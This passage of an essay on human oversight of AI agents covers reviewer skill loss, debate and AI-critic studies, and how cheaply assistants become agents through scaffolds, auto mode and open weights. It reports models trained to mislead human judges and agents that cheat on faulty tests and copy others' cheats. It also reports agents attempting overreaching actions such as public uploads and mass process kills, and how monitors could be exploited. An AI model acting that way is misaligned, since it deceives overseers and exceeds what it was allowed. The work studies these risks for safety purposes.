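Practice probably has to resemble the failures that matter. Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so operators should learn general strategies for diagnosing problems. For someone who supervises agents, this might mean investigating an unfamiliar failure without help, instead of regularly writing routine code by hand.

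People don't always comply when told to work without AI. In an early version of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After clearer warnings, about 25% still did. A company that schedules a day without AI may therefore need to block the tools.

*The oversight paradox* proposes asking whether the person in the loop could still do the job without AI. This test is useful when that person is a doctor or a lawyer, but it is too strict where checking work is much easier than doing it, as with a mathematical proof. It also will not help with work that no expert could do or judge unaided.

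### What skill loss would mean for control

None of these studies measured how people's skill at supervising AI changes over months or years. They tested how well pilots, doctors and programmers performed with the machine switched off, which is a related but different skill. Part of the difficulty, according to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), is that the largest records of AI use cover millions of interactions but not what people learned, while experiments that measure learning have at most about a thousand participants. A company with many reviewers could measure this change by planting errors every few months, tracking how many each reviewer catches, and randomly assigning some reviewers to practise without AI.

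A modest loss of skill could greatly weaken a check that relies on good reviewers. Detection in the Polish study fell by about 21% in relative terms. If a reviewer's detection rate fell by the same proportion from 90%, it would be 71%, and the share of harmful acts getting through would almost triple, from 10% to 29%. For a reviewer who started at 50%, that share would rise only to 60%. Skill loss could therefore do the most damage at a company with unusually good reviewers, and the company could keep citing the 90% it measured when it introduced the check, even after the rate had fallen.

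Skill loss also affects what people can do after they notice a problem. Bainbridge distinguished processes that operators can simply shut down from those they have to keep under control, such as an aircraft in flight. A programmer can stop a coding assistant and lose little. But if an AI system ran a power grid and nobody remembered how to run the grid by hand, stopping the system could cause a blackout that people did not know how to end. They might not dare to stop it, even though they could. Loss of control includes cases in which regaining control is extremely difficult or damaging, so people could move closer to it by forgetting how to manage without AI, even if the system had never done anything wrong.

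## Tests of whether people can judge work beyond their own ability

A reviewer who has lost no skill, pays close attention and has plenty of time could still approve something harmful because the work is beyond their ability. Extra care helps people find mistakes they would recognise, but the most capable AI systems can make mistakes, or hide things, that their reviewers would not recognise.

### When checking is easier than doing

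This gap in ability matters much less when an answer, such as a mathematical proof, is easier to check than to find. If a proof is written in a formal language, a small program called a kernel can check every step, so the reviewer doesn't need to follow the argument.

Someone still has to check that a formal statement means what people intended, because a proof-checking kernel would accept a valid proof of a wrongly translated statement. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) presents formal translations of theorems from 50 papers in a leading journal. AI audits found mistakes in 11 of the translations after people had written and reviewed them. In another seven cases, the original paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. People's instructions to AI agents are far vaguer than theorems, and a kernel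 can't check whether an agent deleted the folder the user meant.

Proofs in ordinary mathematical prose take much more work to check. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), a test of AI systems on research problems, used 30 specialist referees, three for each problem. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) reuses their reports but leaves out one error-prone system and any solution on which the referees disagreed, which left 16 solutions, 13 of them flawed. If the other three systems each attempted all ten problems, the referees agreed on only about half of the 30 solutions, though some of the disagreements may have been over how serious an error was.

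For many tasks, checking the work is about as hard as doing it. The only way to be sure of a long calculation may be to do it again, preferably by another method. A reviewer who couldn't have done the calculation can't check it this way.

### Physics answers that experts wrongly marked wrong

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in theoretical physics, each with a definite answer that is hard to guess. A world expert would typically need about a day or less to solve one, and no physicist would have the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of them. The best AI agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, answered 49 correctly at an average cost of under $3.

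At first the agent's score looked lower because the researchers had marked several more of its answers wrong for not matching the specialists' own solutions. When the specialists rechecked those solutions, they found subtle errors they had missed. After they corrected the errors, the agent's answer turned out to be right in every one of these cases.

The researchers found the mistakes only because the two answers differed. If an agent had made the same error as the specialist, nobody would have had a reason to check again. The researchers also had numbers to compare, whereas a reviewer who gets a plan or program from an agent usually has no reference answer.

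This experience could also change how reviewers behave. Suppose three of the 50 original solutions were faulty. The agent would then have been right in three of its four disagreements with the specialists, and a reviewer who knew this would have good reason to doubt themselves whenever they disagreed with it. The physicians in the heart-sound trial seem to have doubted themselves in the same way, with much less justification. This is a good policy when the agent's errors are honest mistakes, but it would also make reviewers less likely to catch a misaligned system that had earned their trust by usually being right.

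Redoing the work is also expensive. When an agent does a day of an expert's work for $3, a company will probably check a few answers and trust the rest.

### Training on human approval

The problem gets worse if a system learns to produce whatever reviewers approve. Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developers train the first model to give answers with high predicted ratings. If people sometimes approve wrong answers that sound right, this training can reward the model for giving such answers.

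Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small models that are now long out of date. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. Its 35 human judges, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to choose between two answers and could read the passage as they did so. The other model wrote short programs. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. The researchers trained one version of the question-answering model to score highly with a predictor of judgements on this particular task, and another to score highly with a predictor of people's general preferences. They trained the programming model by rewarding code that passed the two easiest tests, which roughly imitated how the students checked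 it.

The training barely made the models more accurate, but it made their wrong answers much more convincing:

| Task | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific training | 41% | 65% |
| Questions, general training | 47% | 70% |
| Programs | 30% | 48% |

In the worst case, the judges' detection rate fell from 53% to 30%. Those who checked programs spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after the models' training than before it, so the drop wasn't due to less effort. The question-answering model had become better at inventing evidence and arguing consistently for a wrong answer. The programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the few simple tests the students tried.

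In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast doubt on the cause. They found that the training code cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The model that predicted approval didn't see the passages. The system being trained could hardly learn to answer correctly, so it could improve its score only by being persuasive. When they restored the passages and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the misleading effect disappeared. They did this for only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the part with human judges.

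The critics still accept that training on human approval can reward misleading people, and say this has happened in real products that companies optimised for user feedback. Their criticism means the experiment by Wen and colleagues is poor evidence about how often ordinary training has this effect. The experiment is still useful evidence about what happens to human judges once a model has become persuasive, for whatever reason. However, the judges had three minutes, which isn't enough to read a passage of several thousand words.

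The flaw in the experiment may also resemble a problem that is harder to fix. Developers can restore a missing passage, but if a task is too hard for the people who rate the answers, their ratings will again contain little information about which answers are right, and a model could again gain more from being convincing than from being correct.

### AI critics

If people can't find the errors, AI might point them out. In an early test of this at OpenAI, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model to criticise code and compared it with contractors who had typically used Python for five years and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Other contractors had hidden subtle bugs in the code, and the model found substantially more of them than the reviewers did. It also found hundreds of errors in answers that people had rated "flawless" when preparing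 training data for ChatGPT.

But the critic also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who started from its comments and deleted the bad ones caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, and made fewer false reports.

AI critics also miss some kinds of errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI reviewers. The best found 71 and the worst 30, but together they found 93, so combining different systems helps a lot. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. This is worrying for loss of control because leaving something out is an obvious way for a system to hide what it is doing. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so it is unclear how much time an editor would need to separate the 93 real errors from them.

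People can benefit from an AI's help even when the AI is better than they are at the task. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether cases met the requirements for a default judgment, a ruling against someone who hasn't responded to a lawsuit. The AI assistant did better than unaided people on every requirement, and people using the assistant generally did better than either the assistant or people alone. They caught most of its wrong recommendations but followed some. People can look up legal requirements and compare them with the documents, which probably made the assistant's mistakes easier to catch.

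### Debate between models

A critic is less useful if the reviewer can't tell whether its criticism is right. Debate is meant to get around this by having two AI systems argue for opposite answers, with a person judging which has won. The hope is that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie, so a judge who couldn't have found a flaw can still recognise it when the opposing system points it out.

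*The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises a mathematical argument for debate. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can do only a modest amount of computation can reach the right answer to any question in a class called PSPACE. These are problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if that would take an astronomical amount of time. The debaters narrow the dispute down to one small step, and the judge has to check only that step. Real debaters don't play perfectly, though, and an honest one may fail to find the flaw in a long and confusing argument.

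Experiments with people have given modest support to debate between AI models as an aid to human judgment. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological topics. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false belief about the topic. Participants chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements and participants could question it, accuracy went from 51% to 49%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

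An approval prompt is more like the single adviser, since one system both proposes an action and argues for it. Adding an opponent may help, but people still chose wrongly after 42% of the debates, when guessing would have been wrong 50% of the time. Combining several people's votes and giving more weight to the confident ones raised accuracy to 65%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy.

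The results were mixed when weaker AI models judged the debates. Accuracy rose from 85% to 90% for GPT-5.2 and fell from 85% to 79% for Claude Sonnet 4, though chance could explain the fall. Companies that want to save human time by using a cheap model as the judge can't assume that debate will help it as it helped people. Earlier studies that Carro and colleagues review also had mixed results. Debate helped when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, but otherwise it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

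*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that the models work together to reduce their disagreement to a simpler point, which the judge then checks. This should be easier for the judge than weighing two polished speeches. But the method depends on the models disagreeing, and two copies of a misaligned model might not.

None of these experiments had people judging work that no human could do. To estimate what happens as the gap between overseer and AI grows, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) set weaker AI systems against stronger ones in four games and measured ability on the Elo scale, which is used in chess. On that scale, a player 400 points weaker than its opponent should win about one in 11 ordinary contests. With a 400-point gap in general ability, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate. In the other three games (finding a hidden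 opponent, spotting faults planted in code, and a war game), it succeeded between 9.4% and 13.5% of the time. Success rates fell further when the system being overseen was stronger still.

These percentages come from a model of artificial games with AI overseers, so they don't predict how often a person would catch a real system. The difference between the games is more informative. In debate, the overseer has an ally as capable as the opponent, while someone looking for a planted fault in code has none. Approving an agent's commands is much more like looking for planted faults than judging a debate.

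In December 2026, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

### What people add when AI does most of the checking

If AI is the better checker, a company could leave most of the checking to it, as auto mode in Claude Code does for commands, and use people only where they are still useful. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind. An AI system and hundreds of paid raters judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual raters and 80.6% for the majority vote of the raters who saw each sentence.

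On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, its accuracy fell to only 60.5%, while the raters' majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time. Using the raters' verdicts for these sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When the raters could also see the web pages and quotations that the AI had found, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%.

Raters who saw the AI's verdict and reasoning did better when the AI was right but worse when it was wrong. Those who saw only the evidence also did better when the AI was right, but did no worse when it was wrong. A company could apply this to an approval prompt by showing which files a command would delete and leaving out the agent's argument for deleting them. But in a later round, when the raters had become more skilled, the evidence no longer helped, and seeing the AI's full output with its confidence made them less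 accurate.

People judged three in twenty sentences, and their help removed almost 30% of the AI's errors, even though they were worse than the AI overall. No person in the combined system judged the roughly 125 sentences that the AI was confident about but got wrong, which made up about three-quarters of the remaining errors. Because a dishonest AI checker could misreport its confidence, people would also have to check a random sample of the cases it was sure about.

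People can also correct the AI checker. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI system flagged 29 errors in AI-written proofs, and experts confirmed 26 of them. In the other three cases, it had faulted a proof for leaving out something that the theorem didn't ask for. Human reviewers make mistakes too. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found no confirmed substantive error in the main results of ten advances that OpenAI had announced, but it had to correct human reviewers' judgements.

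People also contribute before there is any work to check. Chandra and colleagues think physicists are still better at choosing which problems are worth solving and at changing direction when one proves too hard, though they say they can't measure this. Jain and colleagues argue that people will remain the authority on what people want, however capable AI becomes. This is a good reason to keep people involved in setting goals, and it is relevant to gradual loss of control, but it doesn't make anyone better at spotting a dangerous command.

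### Rejecting a cheat without stopping the cheating

Even if a human or AI reviewer recognises the harmful act and blocks it, the system that attempted it and any other system that saw the attempt may be just as likely to try it afterwards.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty, so correct code would fail it. The agents could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test, but their instructions forbade them to write code designed to pass it. Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those that could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record.

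In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. That detection rate of over 99% is far higher than people achieved in any of the experiments on supervising agents. Yet 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that saw these cheats in the record cheated too, even though nearly all the cheats were marked as rejected. Some of these agents might have cheated anyway. In a different experiment, where the instructions mentioned that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated before they had seen anyone's work.

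Better evidence comes from tests in which Vaid showed agents the same cheat and changed only the label. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Rejection helps, but most agents still copied the cheat. One likely reason is that the cheat showed them a method that worked on the faulty test, whereas no honest solution worked.

The simple model assumes that p, the chance that an action is harmful, doesn't depend on what the reviewer does, but here it did. Suppose 94% of agents cheat after seeing a cheat accepted and 34% cheat after seeing one rejected. If a reviewer catches 90% of cheats, about 40% of the agents that see a reviewed cheat would then cheat themselves. If the reviewer catches only 13.6%, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, about 86% would. These figures are rough because they combine different experiments, but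 they show how each missed cheat could lead to further attempts.

Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating more than rejection alone. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning that named the faulty test and the rule reduced this to 12, and a second reduced it to 2. Warnings were much less effective once a cheat had been accepted into the record, and 82% of agents then cheated despite a warning. This suggests that a company should tell its agents why it rejected their work and keep that work where other agents can't copy it.

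All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The cheating also didn't always spread to new work. In large networks of agents, none of the 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem cheated on it. Agents that cheat on a faulty test may also have no tendency to undermine human control, which is a very different act.

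The models differed greatly, however. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Among the other models, many agents were still willing to cheat even with a nearly perfect reviewer. A person who stops an agent from disabling its monitoring and then lets it carry on with the task has prevented one attempt by a system that may well try again.

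## How cheaply an assistant becomes an agent

A company that worries about what agents might try gets only limited protection from assistive deployment, in which a person carries out every action, because turning the same model into an agent takes very little work.

### The loop around the model

By itself, a language model takes in text and produces text. A chat assistant shows that text to a person, who decides what to do with it. To make an agent, a programmer adds a scaffold, which is software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a repeating cycle of steps. A basic scaffold does the following:

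1. It sends the model the task, a list of tools and a record of everything so far.
2. It reads the model's reply, which names a tool and how to use it, such as a command to run.
3. It runs the command.
4. It adds the result to the record and starts again, until the model replies that the task is finished.

A simple version of the loop fits in a few dozen lines of code. An approval prompt is a small addition between the second and third steps, and the loop works just as well without it.

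Suppose that fixing the program that will not build takes 12 steps: reading four files, running five commands and changing three files. With a chat assistant, the programmer does these steps by hand, pasting in the files and error messages and typing the commands that the model suggests. An agent does the steps itself. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the product originally asked for approval by default before every file change and shell command, which would mean eight prompts here. In auto mode, there would be no prompts unless the automated check blocked something. In all three cases, the programmer also decides whether to start the task and whether to accept the result.

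| Arrangement | Who carries out the steps | Human decisions during the work | Total human decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant | Programmer | 12 | 14 |
| Agent with manual approval | Scaffold | 8 | 10 |
| Agent with automated checks | Scaffold | 0 | 2 |

The model and the 12 steps are the same each time. Switching from chat to an agent removes only four decisions, and changing the approval setting removes another eight. In the same proportions, a 1,000-step task would take 1,002 decisions in chat, about 669 with the agent, and 2 once the approval setting is changed. Hardly anyone would make 1,002 decisions, so long tasks go to agents or aren't done with the model at all.

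The count leaves out one advantage of chat, which is that the programmer decides what the model sees. An agent can open files that nobody meant to show it. But a programmer who pastes in each suggested command without reading it is not really making 12 decisions.

### What the conversion costs

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) collects results on tools, scaffolds and other additions that developers make after a model's main training. It compares them by estimating how much more computing power the training would have needed to produce the same improvement. If a model trained with computing power C does as well with the addition as a plain model trained with C′, the "compute-equivalent gain" is C′/C.

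| Addition | Gain | One-off cost, as a share of training | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer: further training to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 times on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| WebGPT: further training to use a web browser | Over 13 times on answering questions | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| LATS: a scaffold that tries actions, reflects on failures and searches for better ones | Over 10 times on programming | None | About 80 times higher |

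GPT-3.5 with the LATS scaffold did better on a set of programming problems than GPT-4 with a basic prompt, even though GPT-4 had taken roughly ten times as much computing power to train. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing that went into GPT-4 cost about $50 million. Further training at 0.1% of that cost would come to $50,000, excluding programmers' salaries. A great many organisations could afford that, compared with the very few that could afford $50 million.

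A running cost 80 times higher matters to a company with millions of users, but much less to someone who wants one task done, since an answer that normally costs one cent would cost 80 cents.

These figures are rough because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and the gains apply to particular tests. Toolformer, for example, had access to a translation system but got no better at translation. The measure also doesn't work for tasks such as deleting a folder, which no amount of extra training lets a model do without a tool.

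People tried turning assistants into agents almost as soon as the models seemed good enough. AutoGPT, a free program, gave GPT-4 access to the internet and prompted it to list sub-tasks, put them in order, store them and carry them out. In April 2023, about a month after GPT-4 came out, AutoGPT was the top trending project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

Scaffolds let models of that time act as agents but didn't make them very capable ones. Davidson and colleagues describe how Kinniment and others tested four agents on skills they would need to copy themselves and keep running without help. The agents could generally search files for a password, but none managed to create a Bitcoin wallet.

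Even so, Boiko and others connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment that year, as Davidson and colleagues also describe. Given a single instruction, such as to synthesise ibuprofen, their agent could look up the method, plan the experiment, and write code for a laboratory robot and instructions for the people helping. Better models have since given agents much of the ability that the early ones lacked.

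Running an agent can also be cheap. The best physics agent that Chandra and colleagues tested solved research problems for under $3 each. Most users no longer have to build a scaffold, because AI companies sell ready-made agents.

### A change of default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who had set a different default kept it. Large organisations and developers who reach the model through other companies' cloud services still had to opt in, though Anthropic planned to change their default within about a month. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its Claude apps on the same three plans.

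When the automated check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. People therefore still make some decisions, mostly about actions the check has flagged as suspicious.

An individual can switch modes with a keyboard shortcut, and an administrator can switch a whole company, without retraining the model or writing a new scaffold. Garner Health, a customer, used its central settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, offers similar settings, one with automated review and another with full access.

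The new default, auto mode, removes a check for programmers who read every prompt carefully but adds one for the many who had already bypassed their prompts. It even sets aside users' own rules if those rules are broad enough to let the agent run any code. The software company Gusto adopted auto mode because tired engineers were starting to skip permission checks altogether.

The change may well have made the product safer against ordinary mistakes. Based on Anthropic's experiment with testers, the share of dangerous commands that got through would fall from 86.4% to 11%, so people would have to use the agent almost eight times as much for the same number to get through.

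Automating the check also changes how it can fail. Different programmers at least sometimes overlook different things, but the automated check has the same weaknesses in every session, so a misaligned model that found one could exploit it everywhere at once. Anthropic's accounts of what the check has blocked show that agents can be inventive without any sign of bad intent. When an upload to an internal drive failed, one agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Another tried to stop processes on about 2,000 machines or groups of programs at once, and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of chips.

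Fewer approvals have an obvious commercial appeal. Anthropic reports that auto mode users among its Team and Enterprise customers complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to code). The most productive programmers may have adopted it first, so auto mode itself may add less than 25%. But most software companies would find even a 10% gain hard to turn down.

### Open weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. With a hosted model, the developer keeps the weights, and users send requests to the developer's computers. The developer can look for misuse, close an account, change the model or withdraw it. If the developer publishes the weights, it loses these powers over the copies people download.

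Toolformer trained GPT-J, a model with open weights, to use tools, at about 0.1% of the model's original training cost. Someone could use the same method to train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests. They could also run the model in a loop with no approval prompt, no automated check and no record that anyone else could read.

Publishing a model's weights lets outside researchers examine it and lets a hospital use it without sending patients' data to another company. But the developer can't recall the copies. If a reviewer catches the model doing harm, users can withdraw their own copies, but nobody can immediately withdraw the model everywhere.

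How much this matters depends on how capable the open models are. If they trail the best hosted models by six months, controls on hosted models give people about six months before anyone can run an equally capable model without those controls. That delay is useful if people use it to prepare, but assistive deployment is not a permanent barrier.

### Can AI stay a tool?

People argued about this well before language models could do much. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, an organisation that worked on AI risk, for neglecting "tool AI". His example, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the user can take, change or ignore, and it has no goal that it could advance by tricking the user.

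Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that both start by calculating the action that best achieves some aim. A tool then explains that action to a person, while an agent carries it out. Karnofsky argued that programmers can nearly always separate the two steps, so they can choose the safer version.

This is a good argument that tool AI is possible, but it also shows how little separates a tool from an agent. With today's language models, the second step is in the scaffold, so the choice belongs to whoever writes or configures the scaffold, not only to the model's developer. In *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype, had already asked Karnofsky whether it would be "rather trivial" to turn such a tool into an agent by adding a main loop. Karnofsky answered "Probably though not definitely", reasoning that a program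 that can only send data might achieve less than a well-funded person.

Karnofsky was more worried that a person would use a powerful tool to seize control of the world. He argued that anyone who launched a dangerous agent out of greed would be ignoring ordinary caution, and that the remedy was security to stop them. That is a fair reply, but it means that tool AI is safe only if something else prevents people from turning it into an agent. He also expected people to relax the checks in some cases, such as by letting a tool skip some steps of human review once it was clear that it collected data as intended.

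A system administrator who commented on Karnofsky's original post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, described routinely writing programs that answered a question and, once they were reliable, letting them act with as little human input as possible. The administrator said it had taken long experience and many errors to learn to do this without making a mess, and there were still surprises. In this account, each step follows because the last one worked, and nobody makes a reckless decision to build an agent.

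### Is advice safe?

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute argued in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that advice from a very capable system would be less safe than it sounds, because the system has to choose what to tell the user, and that choice depends on what its designers optimised. He borrows an example in which someone asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system takes no action except to reply that death is certain and near, but the patient then commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

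People may also be unable to check the advice. If a system proposes a DNA sequence and predicts that its protein will cure cancer, nobody can tell from reading the sequence whether the protein will fold as predicted. People could test the protein in a laboratory, which is slower but much better than trusting the prediction. Requiring explanations that people understand brings back the first problem, because the system then has to select explanations by their effect on people.

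Yudkowsky also disputed the idea that software naturally waits for approval. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mixture without anyone's approval. Designers involve people only when human advice is useful enough to justify asking for it, and usually it isn't.

Events have given both some support. Karnofsky was right that a system could become very capable and still mostly answer questions, as chat assistants did for several years. But this did not settle the matter, as Yudkowsky had said it wouldn't, because people can follow bad advice and developers soon gave the same models tools. Yudkowsky also admitted that he had made little progress in stating precisely what people gain when a human approves an AI's suggestion. That was a large gap in the argument, because the value of tool AI depends on the answer.

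### Why agents are worth more

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen made the economic case against tool AIs in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The word "want" in the title is figurative, since it is users who want agents. They ask for directions or for advice on which shares to buy because they want to reach a destination or make a profit.

People also slow the work down. If human decisions take up a share h of a task's time, speeding up everything else can make the task at most 1/h times as fast. Suppose an agent works for 10 minutes and its user spends another 10 on approvals. Removing the approvals halves the total time. If a later model does the same work in one minute, approvals take up 10 of the 11 minutes, and removing them makes the task 11 times as fast. Removing the person therefore becomes more tempting as the AI improves.

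Gwern gives the history of "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first the people chose most of the moves, but later they mostly picked from the programs' suggestions. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. This is good evidence that a person can eventually lower average performance. It is weaker evidence about rare disasters, because the worst outcome in chess is a lost game.

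A second argument is that agents will be more intelligent, because a system that can act can choose which data to learn from, run experiments and look things up. Gwern adds a simple proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always decline to act, and then it is a tool. The proof assumes the agent has learned when acting is a mistake. It also leaves out the harm a mistake can do, which might lead a hospital to prefer the tool even if the agent usually did better. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue.

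Language models only partly fit the argument about intelligence, since they got much of their ability from predicting existing text, without acting on anything. They fit the economic argument much better. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, notes that AI companies are trying to make their models more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. It adds that wanting docile tools isn't enough to get them, because training AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent.

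### Bounded services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) is the most developed reply to these arguments. Drexler expected advanced AI to take the form of many services, each with a limited task, such as translating a document, designing a spacecraft or developing another service. Together these services could do anything a single general agent could, so companies would have little reason to build a general agent that modified itself and pursued broad goals.

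Drexler uses "agent" more narrowly than to mean any system that carries out many steps with tools. A coding agent that repairs one program and stops could count as a bounded service. Turning an assistant into this kind of agent takes little work, but adding a loop doesn't by itself give a model long-term aims. In Bengio and colleagues' terms, a scaffold gives a model the opportunity and some of the capability to undermine human control, but not necessarily the propensity.

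Drexler also separated tactical decisions from strategic ones. Missile defence and financial trading require speed, so competition will push people to hand them over to AI. Long-term strategy does not require speed, and a system that could make an excellent decision could just as well offer a leader several excellent options. Leaders would keep their authority because they would gain little and risk a lot by giving it up.

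Claude Code's users behave partly as this theory predicts. They approve nearly all commands or let an automated check do it, but they often reject plans. However, tactical decisions that nobody examines can cause harm, as in the supplier invoice example.

Drexler thought bounded services would make general agents easier to build, with "no bright line" between the two, and did not claim that the services would be safe in themselves. He thought it likely that someone would build a general agent unless others prevented it, though by then people might have advanced services to defend themselves with. So even the strongest case for keeping AI within limits relies on further protection against people who build AI without those limits.

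### AI trained not to act

Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, and others have proposed building AI without agency from the start. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls such a system a "Scientist AI". Its developers would train it on an objective that doesn't depend on interacting with the world, or restrict it to hypothetical questions, so that it has less chance to develop aims or influence events through its answers. One proposed use is research on how to build more capable AI safely, which the paper describes as especially dangerous to attempt with agents.

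Training a system to have no aims goes further than giving an ordinary model a chat interface. An assistant with hidden aims could slant its advice. If the training worked, the system would have no reason to do this, and a person checking its answers would only need to look for unintentional mistakes.

But someone could still put the system in a loop. A short program could list the possible actions, use the system to estimate how likely each one is to achieve some goal, and carry out the most promising. Tallinn suggested such a "master" program in 2011. The programmer would choose the goal, so the main danger would be misuse or a badly chosen goal rather than a goal the model had acquired in training.

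Such a loop might also be clumsy. With 100 possible actions at each of 20 steps, choosing one step at a time takes a manageable 2,000 questions, but comparing every possible plan would take 100^20, which is impossible. The program would need a good way to rule out nearly all of the plans, and a capable Scientist AI might be able to suggest one. A non-agentic model is therefore harder to convert than a chat assistant that can already use tools, but a determined team with access to it could probably still do it.

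### How much protection is left?

If conversion is so easy, assistive deployment may seem to give almost no protection. Some obstacles remain, though.

A company that hosts a model can control how people use it. It can't directly see whether a person or a program is reading the replies, but it can infer that a program is involved when an account answers 1,000 long messages in an hour, because no human could. If the company limited an account to one request every 30 seconds, a task of 1,000 steps would take more than eight hours. That would make it inconvenient to secretly turn an assistant into an agent, and the company could still close the account. But the same companies sell agents, so they have little reason to stop customers from using them. They are more likely to look for harmful use, and doing so is valuable whether or not the customer's system counts as an agent.

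Liability could give users a reason to keep AI in an advisory role, especially if the law made whoever switched off a human check pay for the damage. But if only users were liable, a developer could sell a model that was easy to turn into an agent and leave the risk to its customers. If only the developer were liable, users would have little reason to keep the check.

Developers could also leave agentic skills out of a model's training. But Davidson and colleagues found that adding skills typically cost less than 1% of what the original training cost, which suggests that someone who had the weights could soon add them. Those figures are from 2023, however, and Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from work done after the initial training. If developers now spend much more on teaching models to act, an outsider might also have to spend more to add those skills.

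Long tasks are another obstacle. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and nothing corrects its errors, it completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time, so an improvement that looks small can make a nearly useless agent useful. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that agents could reliably complete programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier, and agents now often finish a day's work. Even an unreliable agent can do a lot of harm, because deleting a folder takes only one step.

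So it makes little sense to judge a model's safety by the product it is first sold in. Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", in which protective measures are applied before a model reaches a dangerous level of ability, to allow for abilities that later additions might give it. For a chat assistant, that would mean testing the model with good tools and a good scaffold before release, even if the developer had no plans to sell it as an agent.

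### One careful company among many

If a clinic uses a chat assistant only to draft letters, gives it no tools, and has a doctor send each letter, there is very little risk that the assistant will delete the clinic's records. That is true even though someone elsewhere could turn the same model into an agent. The assistant could still give bad advice, but the clinic has removed most of the ways it could act directly.

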